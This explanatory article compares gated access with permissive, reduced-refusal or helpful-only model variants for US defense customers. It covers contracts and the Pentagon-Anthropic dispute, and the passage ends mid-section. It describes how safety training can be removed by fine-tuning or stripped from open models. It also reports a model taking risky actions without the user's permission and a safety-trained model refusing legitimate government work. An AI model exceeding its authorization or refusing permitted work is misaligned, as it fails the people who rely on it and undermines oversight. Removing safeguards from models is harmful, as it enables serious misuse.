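# Gated access or unrestricted variants: two ways to supply AI models to defense customers

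## What are the two ways to serve a defense customer?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, write text and computer code on request, and recent ones can also operate other software for the user. Their makers sell them to the public, businesses, and military and intelligence agencies. The main such agency in the United States is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says the department and other national security agencies use the model for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

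Some of that work conflicts with how companies build the public product. They train it to refuse requests that could help someone do serious harm, and much military work looks like that from the wording alone. A company can deal with this in two ways. Under gated access, it serves one model to everyone and lifts some restrictions only for users it has vetted. Or it can make a permissive fork, a separately trained variant that refuses less, or hardly at all, and keep it alongside the standard model for particular customers.

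### How a model comes to refuse

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further.

Training sets a model's weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of that model, names two of the post-training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training shifts the weights toward the answers they prefer. In the other method, an AI system makes the judgments. The stated aim is an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. Refusals are a tendency the model learns in post-training, not a list of forbidden topics inside the weights that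 an engineer could edit.

The hard cases are requests where the user's intent is unclear and the answer could serve an innocent or a harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on OpenAI's training methods, calls these dual-use and describes training a model to answer them partially, with cautions and safer alternatives, where earlier models refused flatly. By OpenAI's own measurements, a GPT-5 model trained this way scored 9 percentage points higher on safety for dual-use prompts than its older o3 model, and was also more helpful. But better training can't recover information that the prompt doesn't contain. A criminal and a soldier may type the same sentence, so the company has to know something about the user to tell them apart.

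### Five places for a restriction

Safety training puts a restriction in the weights, so every copy of the model has it. The restriction works even on machines the vendor has no connection to.

A restriction can also sit in the safety stack, the software that runs around the model. Its main component is the classifier, a separate program that reads prompts or outputs and blocks or flags those in a forbidden category. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a public example in detail. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic tuned these classifiers to be cautious and reported that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company can adjust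 a classifier in an afternoon without retraining anything, and can set it differently for different customers. A bare copy of the weights, however, comes with no classifier.

A supplier can also place restrictions on the user's account. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different customer permissions. Anthropic sells Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, for whom it has lifted the cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI similarly limits unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

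A provider can also review traffic after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests. Review can't prevent the first bad answer, but it can lead the provider to close the account before the user gets many more.

The last place is the contract, along with the usage policy it usually incorporates. A clause can't block a use by itself, so someone has to notice the breach and be willing to act on it, and the wording may be open to dispute. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* quotes an Anthropic policy under which bans on designing or using weapons and on "malicious cyber operations" remain in force. Anthropic also lists cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude, so what the cyber ban covers depends largely on how "malicious"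 is interpreted.

One deal can use several of these places. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" (an any-lawful-use term) but sets limits on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of people in the United States. OpenAI says it supplies only safety-trained models, serves them from the cloud, runs and updates the classifiers itself, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It also claims that other laboratories have reduced or removed their guardrails in national security work and rely mainly on usage policies, but it gives no evidence and does not name the laboratories.

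The two designs treat the five places differently:

| Where the restriction sits | Gated access | Permissive fork |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safety training stays | Safety training is missing, or weaker in chosen areas |
| Safety stack | Stays, with some classifiers loosened or off for vetted users | Optional |
| User's account | Decides which restrictions apply to whom | Decides who can reach the fork |
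| Review after the fact | Stays, wherever the vendor can see the traffic | Optional, with the same limit |
| Contract and usage policy | Stays | Stays, and may be the main restriction left |

By definition, a fork gives up only the first row, the model's own refusals. A company could still surround a very permissive model with classifiers, identity checks and logs, but it couldn't fall back on the model's refusals if those outer layers fail or the customer's network can't accommodate them. This is a practical concern on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or the vendor, because the vendor can't monitor traffic there under either design.

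### Helpful-only and reduced-refusal models

Forks differ in how much safety training they remove. A helpful-only model follows instructions but lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Zhao and Dong (2025) built such variants from openly published models and, in *Jinx*, describe the type as never refusing a user's query. A reduced-refusal model refuses less in chosen areas, such as classified documents or cybersecurity, and keeps its other safety training.

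A developer can make a fork in two ways. It can leave the safety part out of post-training, so that the model learns to follow instructions but not to decline them. Or it can fine-tune a finished, safety-trained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case ones where the right answer is to comply. If the examples cover one field, refusals should decrease mostly in that field. If the set is broad enough, the result approaches a helpful-only model.

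OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 to make GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has a lower refusal boundary for legitimate security work, and offered it only to its most thoroughly vetted customers. Anthropic's Claude Gov, built for national security agencies, is the best-known example outside cybersecurity. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, compares two of Anthropic's statements about it, that the models refuse less when they handle classified material and that they went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. Both statements can be true, because a company can give two models the same test and accept different results.

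AI companies used helpful-only models internally well before the present argument over defense customers, because testers need them. If a safety-trained model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous virus, the tester can't tell whether it is able to. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic therefore tested several snapshots (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Some had gone through broad safety training, some were helpful-only, and one was the candidate for release. For its evaluations on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. For the slower biology tests, in which human participants or expert testers worked with the model, it used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It compared automated scores to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the released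 model in the relevant areas.

Anthropic continued the practice with Claude Opus 5, testing whether the model could run an influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability required. The fully trained version kept refusing, so testing it alone would not have shown whether the model had that ability.

Outside testers want the same thing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that querying helpful-only models with the classifiers off gives a better idea of the upper bound on a model's dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack, but they think access controls, audit trails and legal agreements can probably contain that risk. Their proposals deal with a small number of testers working for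 days or weeks, while a defense agency would have many more users and no end date. Still, a company that decided to supply a helpful-only model would probably already have one.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

An aligned model behaves as its developers intend. The term covers two behaviors that matter separately here. The first is refusing harmful requests, which limits what users can do with the model. The second is staying within what the model has been authorized to do, which means asking before it takes a risky step, keeping to the assigned task, and stopping when told to.

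In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith make a similar distinction. They ask Claude to be "broadly safe", meaning that it does not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, and "broadly ethical", which includes avoiding harmful actions. When the two conflict, safety generally comes first. They say the document covers Anthropic's general-access models and that some models for specialized uses do not fully fit it.

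A model can have one of the two properties without the other. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower rate of excessive refusals than other recent Claude models and a comparable overall rate of misaligned behavior. It also found that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer-use tasks without asking the user's permission. Training the model to refuse more harmful requests would not have fixed this fault.

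So a fork may remove the refusals and keep the respect for authorization. A military customer should want this, because an officer who needs offensive code has no use for a program that picks its own targets. Developers would need to test whether they can remove one property without affecting the other. Anthropic's definition of helpful-only refers to removing "harmlessness training" but does not specify what that training includes, so it does not settle the question.

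### One request through both designs

Suppose an operator in a military cyber unit asks for code to break into an adversary's computer.

Under gated access, the vendor's staff and automated identity checks place the account in a tier before the operator types anything. A classifier then checks the operator's request. On an ordinary account, the operator would probably get only a warning or an answer from a weaker model. On a suitably vetted account, the classifier lets the request through, and the model's training determines whether it writes the code, offers something partial or declines. The vendor may keep a record, and a reviewer who finds that the work fell outside the approved use can suspend the account. If the agency itself has broken the terms, the vendor's executives can end the contract.

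OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows where such a request might be refused by comparing answers at different levels of access, including Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's program for vetted security workers. On a default account, asking GPT-5.5 for a working demonstration of a published software flaw either triggers a classifier warning or leads the model to decline and suggest defensive alternatives. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration but declines to try it on a live system. Only the top tier of access allows that step, and it uses a separate variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI says it trained primarily to be more permissive.

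OpenAI says vetted users get wider access because classifiers refuse fewer of their requests. That can't be the full explanation, because in one of the two default outcomes the model itself refused, and loosening a classifier doesn't change the model. Something else must also change, perhaps standing instructions that identify the user to the model, but OpenAI doesn't explain what. A bigger obstacle for the military operator is that the program is for defensive and authorized testing work, and its safeguards still block the exploitation of third-party systems. That includes attacks on an adversary's computer, so a vendor would need another tier with different rules to serve this operator through gated access.

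A request to a permissive fork passes through fewer checks. If the agency manages the accounts, its own administrators decide who may use the model. A classifier may or may not screen the request. The model writes the code because its developers trained it to comply with such requests. If the operator next asks about a pathogen, a reduced-refusal model built for cyber work should still decline, while a helpful-only model would answer. The operator, the commander and the military's lawyers are responsible for judging whether the operation is lawful. No one at the vendor has considered that question, and the vendor learns of it only if it can see the logs.

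Gated access does not really let the vendor judge the target either, because vetting establishes who the operator is but gives little information about whether a particular computer is a lawful target at a given time. OpenAI concedes something similar when it writes that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorized.

If the operator also lets the model run the code it writes, the other meaning of "aligned" matters under both designs. The model may stay on the machine the operator named or move to the next one it can reach, and neither the account tier nor the lack of refusals determines which.

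## What have AI companies supplied to defense and intelligence agencies?

AI companies have supplied at least one reduced-refusal model, several government editions of ordinary chatbots, and some models whose refusal behavior nobody outside the deals can check. The table shows where each product likely falls on the range from standard to helpful-only. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's internal website for AI tools.

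| Product | Where agencies use it | Public information on refusals | Likely place on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov (Anthropic) | Classified networks | Refuses less with classified material; same safety testing as other Claude models | Reduced-refusal |
| ChatGPT Mil (OpenAI) | GenAI.mil, unclassified | Fewer user restrictions than usual, some safeguards kept | Standard or close to it |
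| Gemini for Government (Google) and Grok for Government (xAI) | GenAI.mil, unclassified | Deals similar to OpenAI's | Standard or close to it |
| OpenAI models under the agreement of February 2026 | Classified networks | Safety-trained, according to OpenAI | Standard or reduced-refusal |
| OpenAI "Mission Models" | Delivery unconfirmed | "Minimal refusal rates", in a disputed contract document | Reduced-refusal or helpful-only |
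| Grok and Gemini for classified work | Classified networks | None | Unknown |
| Open models from Nvidia | Classified networks | The customer can retrain them | Up to the customer |

### Claude Gov

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for US national security customers. The company said that agencies were already using the models and that access was limited to people working in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product, who said the models could operate at the top-secret level. Government customers could already use two ordinary Claude 3 models through Amazon's cloud.

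According to Anthropic, Claude Gov refuses less than the company's other models when working with classified information, understands intelligence and defense documents better, is more proficient in certain languages and dialects, and interprets cybersecurity data better. Only the first of these improvements concerns refusals, and it relates to the material a user provides rather than what the user wants done with it. A document with secret markings on the public internet is probably a leak, so a model has some reason to decline to work on it, but intelligence analysts read such documents all day. A company could remove that refusal without making the model any more likely to help design a nerve agent. Anthropic's announcement gives no refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the change went.

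*A Tale of Three Contracts*, a March 2026 post by the commentator thezvi based on public and private sources, says that Claude Gov was not a helpful-only model. According to the post, the model could still refuse requests, classifiers could block a request or flag it for later analysis, and Anthropic engineers working with the customer could monitor queries. The post openly sides with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and thezvi concedes that the private sources may be wrong or lying about some details. But the account fits Anthropic's announcement, and the Pentagon could easily have contradicted the post's claim that nobody had complained of Claude Gov refusing a request it should have accepted.

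Claude Gov is therefore a permissive fork, though a mild one, and it seems to have kept most of its outer layers.

### The 2025 prototype contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The contracts were for developing AI workflows for important national security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes OpenAI's contract as a one-year award won in June, while the news site The Intercept dates it to July and says it runs for two years.

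*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages on the four deals, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the US Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, military intelligence and "warfighting". Under all four contracts, the Pentagon could give the companies test datasets and briefings on its missions, and the companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what risks the next ones may bring.

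All four contracts describe an exchange meant to allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The companies therefore agreed to adapt their models to military work, but "refinement" can mean anything from better instructions to retraining, and the phrase doesn't establish whether they changed what the models refuse to do. Later versions of the contracts added new deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

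Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the documents show that the companies are far more involved in military development than people had understood. She thinks this casts some doubt on the limits the companies claim to have placed on the Pentagon's use of their models. The documents support her first point well, but many pages are heavily redacted, which makes the second harder to judge.

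### GenAI.mil, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

The products with the most potential users are ordinary chatbots. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was available first. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits stopped the plan for Claude. The site is allowed to hold sensitive but unclassified information. It is also connected to the internet, since the Department of War advertised that Gemini there grounds its answers in Google Search.

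OpenAI announced its own deal for GenAI.mil on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom version of ChatGPT that supports "all lawful uses" and has safeguards "at the model and platform level". The company said the data would stay in the government's environment and would not be used to train its public models.

Two days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks, sources say* (Jeans and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed in the deal to remove many of its typical user restrictions, though some guardrails remained. It also reported that Google and xAI had already made similar deals.

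"User restrictions" could mean the usage policy, the classifiers or the model's own refusals. OpenAI's mention of safeguards in the model suggests that at least part of the safety training stayed. Much of the loosening may have been in the policy. For example, a procurement officer who asks a chatbot to summarize a missile contract could break an ordinary rule against weapons work, even though the task is only paperwork. A company can fix that by rewriting the rule.

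According to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on the custom ChatGPT began in February and an OpenAI official expected it in early July, but the Pentagon launched it on 31 August as ChatGPT Mil, alongside Grok for Government. The Department of War described ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. In its press release on Grok, the department named Starshield AI as the supplier, mentioned market research for buyers and supply-chain work as uses, and said 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil since its launch.

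Neither release mentions refusals. The department describes customizing the ChatGPT and Grok products with features and a secure place to run them. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps data within its own environment. A company can do all of this with the standard weights. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* calls the products custom variants, but that does not necessarily mean the models were trained separately.

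At least one user found the military edition more restricted because of missing features, not refusals. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports a US official's complaint that GenAI.mil didn't let users build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps) or connect the tools to an inbox. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took twenty minutes with Claude at home.

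### OpenAI's "guardrails off" statement

A low-refusal model would be most useful on classified networks, because staff use them for mission planning and weapons targeting. Reuters reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing companies to offer their models there without many of the standard restrictions. The Decoder covered the Reuters story under the headline *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, and "unrestricted" goes further than Reuters did. At the time, Claude was the only major chatbot available on classified networks.

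OpenAI signed its agreement for classified use on 27 February. The next day it said it was not giving the Pentagon "'guardrails off' or non-safety trained models" and was still unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. It also said it would not put its models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone).

If true, this statement rules out a helpful-only model under that agreement, but not a reduced-refusal one like GPT-5.5-Cyber. It also covers only that contract at the time of signing. On 2 March the company added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, would need a separate agreement.

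Later assurances have mostly dealt with how the Pentagon may use the technology. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI published in July 2026. Under these principles, OpenAI's contracts bar mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A model could comply with all of these limits while refusing almost no other requests.

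In the same statement of 28 February, OpenAI claimed that competitors had weakened their guardrails and relied on usage policies. It wrote "reduced or removed" in the main text but only "reduced" in the questions and answers below it. Readers would naturally think of Anthropic, whose model was already running on classified networks. If OpenAI did mean Anthropic, "reduced" has some support, since Anthropic had said that Claude Gov refuses less. The rest of the claim conflicts with thezvi's account, in which Claude Gov kept its refusals, its classifiers and its engineers.

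If OpenAI meant Google or xAI, there is little evidence to check the claim against. The Intercept found a "System Oversight" section, with its text fully blacked out, in OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February. It found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet produced those two companies' contracts for classified networks, which may contain one.

### The disputed contract version P00003

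The strongest evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model with few refusals is a document from the same lawsuit. In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract. The update required OpenAI to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines Mission Models as OpenAI models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

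OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day. Three weeks later, the company said it supplied no "guardrails off" models. If the clause was in the version it signed, OpenAI had already agreed to work on models with very few refusals when it told the public how much safety training it was keeping.

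OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company had never agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. He said the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it.

The government's account changed several times:

- The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract.
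- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
- Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, suggested it might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.
- Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the "correct document" would follow, with no definite date.
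- A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

The signature doesn't show which side is right, because two drafts of a contract can have the same number. OpenAI may well have signed a version of P00003 that no longer contained the clause. If so, the Pentagon released an unmarked draft in response to a request that excluded drafts, and its lawyer then mistook it for the signed contract. Both mistakes are plausible, and the second could easily follow from the first if the lawyer looked only at the released file.

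The two denials differ in scope, though. Evans said that OpenAI never agreed to such language, while Bliss spoke only of contracts now in force. If OpenAI had signed the clause on 6 February and dropped it from the 27 February version, only Bliss's denial would be correct.

That later version also has a section titled "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the government redacted everything under the heading. So the agreement for classified networks probably still covers work on Mission Models, though the public can't read how it defines them. Evans's denial, as quoted, addresses the clause on refusal rates but not what the Mission Models are.

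Even the disputed wording is vague about how permissive the models would be. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means little or no safeguards on the model, which would make it close to helpful-only. But the clause ties the models to national security problems and doesn't list the requests they should accept. The Intercept found that the consumer ChatGPT declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Someone drafting a contract might describe a model's refusals as minimal if it accepted that request, even if it still refused to help with a pathogen.

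The "correct document" does not appear to have come out since September. The Intercept (2026) had reported in March that neither OpenAI nor the government would release the contract. The outlet discloses in its reporting that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles in training. Still, OpenAI's account and the document agree that the Pentagon asked for the wording.

### Other suppliers and open models

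The Pentagon has since expanded its pool of AI suppliers. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported agreements announced on 1 May with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had announced earlier in the year. At least one company obtained a clause requiring human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously.

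Nvidia and Reflection matter most for refusals because they work on open models, whose weights a customer can hold and change. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, and that their openness helps in tailoring systems to defense uses. Reflection had not yet released a model. The Pentagon could train the refusals out of an open model on its own machines, as Zhao and Dong did with the open models they used for *Jinx*, and it would not need to ask or tell the vendor.

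The closed models have taken over work that Claude used to do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told Vincent in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. All the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved months earlier, and he said its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. According to Punto Informatico, Claude's military tasks had included analyzing satellite and drone data and choosing targets.

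If that work still includes targeting, ChatGPT on Maven must accept some requests that the consumer version declines. The difference could come from retraining or from instructions that tell the model who its user is and what the task is for. Michael compared the models on speed and user preference, and Vincent does not quote him on refusals.

Poulson found a $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, and calls it the company's largest public payout from the federal government. If he is right, the $200 million in the prototype deal was a ceiling far above any publicly known payment to the company. The contract's value doesn't show which model OpenAI delivered, though Cyber Command is the sort of customer that would want one that will write attack code.

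The other deal looks like gated access. UA.News' *OpenAI gives NATO access to AI models for cyber defense*, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that NATO's communications agency uses OpenAI models to search software for vulnerabilities, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes. The agency gets access through Daybreak, a program for authorized cyber defenders. OpenAI puts the traffic at up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a gated program can serve a military customer on a large scale, at least for defensive work.

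### Training models on classified data

The models described so far can read classified documents but don't learn from them. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies would train military-specific versions of their models on classified data.

According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a company would combine a copy of its model with the classified data inside an accredited data center. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff could see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models did with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

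Training of this kind puts information into the model's weights, where ordinary access rules no longer apply. If asked the right question, a model that has learned a file's contents may repeat them to someone without the clearance to open that file in a database. Punto Informatico gives the example of an employee in one department who learns the names of military personnel that he isn't cleared to know. Leaks to the internet or to the AI companies are less likely, because these networks have no outside connection.

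The plan doesn't require fewer refusals, since a company could train its standard model on surveillance reports and try to preserve its safety training. But the resulting weights would contain secrets, so the company couldn't serve them to the public. Each model trained this way would be a separate military variant that needed its own testing and updates, and the company could no longer serve these customers through gated access to one shared model. Once a company maintains a separate variant, changing that variant's refusals takes little extra work.

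The reports from March describe discussions and plans. Nothing public since then confirms that any company has trained a large language model on classified data.

### Has a helpful-only model reached a defense customer?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI company delivering an unrestricted model to a defense or intelligence agency. No company has announced one, and the released contract pages don't document one. The confirmed variant, Claude Gov, still refuses some requests, according to available accounts. OpenAI has denied supplying models without safety training under its classified agreement. The disputed clause would show at most that OpenAI agreed to work on models with very few refusals, since companies may deliver contracted work late, in a different form or not at all.

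This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. OpenAI's denial covers only OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts, and the release was still missing the most important versions of those contracts, the ones for classified networks. Intelligence agencies also sign their own agreements, and an agency that wanted a helpful-only model would have good reason to classify that fact.

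AI companies have the means to supply unrestricted variants. Anthropic, for one, already runs safety tests with helpful-only models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. An agency could also remove the restrictions from its own copy of an open model without involving the vendor, and a company's denial that it supplied an unrestricted variant would not rule this out.

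## Why does the Pentagon object to models that refuse?

The Pentagon's basic objection is that a supplier, rather than the military, could decide whether a lawful operation gets help from AI. Officials have complained that the model may refuse a task, the contract may forbid a use, and the vendor may change how the next version behaves. A separate, more permissive version trained by the vendor solves only the problem of refusals. The two sides still have to negotiate the contract limits, and the vendor can still train the next version differently.

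Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits against the department. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

### The customer's case

Military planners are used to equipment with known limits, such as the range of a missile. A model's refusals are harder to plan for, because they depend on wording and context and nobody has a complete list of the prompts that trigger them. A headquarters staff might rehearse with a model for months and see its first refusal during a real attack, when the requests are more violent than those in the exercises. By then the staff may have reorganized its work around the model and have nobody left who can do the job by hand in time.

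The department made a version of this argument to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It warned that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's summary of the ruling. The majority found the concern reasonable. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

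The Pentagon's other objection is that an AI company shouldn't decide what the military can do with a model. Congress and the courts set the legal limits on the armed forces, and officers answer to elected leaders. An AI company's executives don't answer to those leaders, and they can change a usage policy whenever they like. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic, he accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

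Thayer (2026) puts the point more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief on the government's side. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he worries about the uncertainty that follows when a vendor the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

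The argument about unpredictability applies to any vendor's safety-trained model. It fits the dispute over Claude less well, because the refusals the government cited in the California case involved a civilian health agency.

### From the any-lawful-use directive to the exclusion

In the fall of 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use term into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

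Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its policy for defense users was already fairly loose. By January it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, so the company evidently did not consider military hacking "malicious" in itself.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He said the department would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the company endangers national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential to national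 security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The written justification came on 2 March, in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who had been negotiating with Anthropic himself. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In his account, the risk grew as the negotiations went on:

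- Anthropic insisted on terms of service that constrained the department beyond what the law requires.
- It claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
- It became "increasingly hostile" in the press while private talks continued.
- Its leaders questioned the use of their technology during active military operations.

The claim about an approval role goes back to a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two exclusions. Lin noted that this was an offer to relax the limits, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Still, an officer has good reason to dislike a rule that requires calling a supplier in the middle of a mission.

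Accounts differ on how Anthropic questioned the operation. In a declaration to the California court, Michael described a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies operational software to the department. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the operation's legality or morality. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Anthropic had gone further and asserted that a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use.

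If Anthropic did assert that, the department had a real warning that the contract limits could interfere with a mission. The stronger version is hard to reconcile with Michael's own memorandum, in which he wrote that the terms clearly permitted the use. Both sides also agree that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation.

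### The model refuses a task

The refusals in the court record happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, declined some prompts from staff. The D.C. Circuit's evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency presumably refers to the same episode.

Anthropic says it fixed the problem after learning of the refusals, by working with the government and the outside firms supplying the model so that the CDC could use it for its mission. The Northern District of California found nothing in the record suggesting that the agency was unhappy with the result. Anthropic also said that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

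This weakens the complaint but doesn't refute it. The episode is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to refuse less, and no evidence about how Claude behaves in combat planning. But it shows that a safety-trained model can refuse legitimate government users, and that the vendor may learn of this only afterward. A unit under attack can't wait for the company to sort out an exception, as a health researcher usually can.

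A permissive fork helps here because the vendor removes the troublesome refusals before delivery instead of waiting for complaints. The disputed P00003 clause called for OpenAI to supply this kind of model.

But fewer refusals would not make the model predictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at the hearing in May that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These remarks apply equally to a helpful-only model, which may misread a satellite image or invent a source. An officer can tell when a model has refused to do the work, but may not notice a confident wrong answer until someone acts on it.

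### The contract forbids a use

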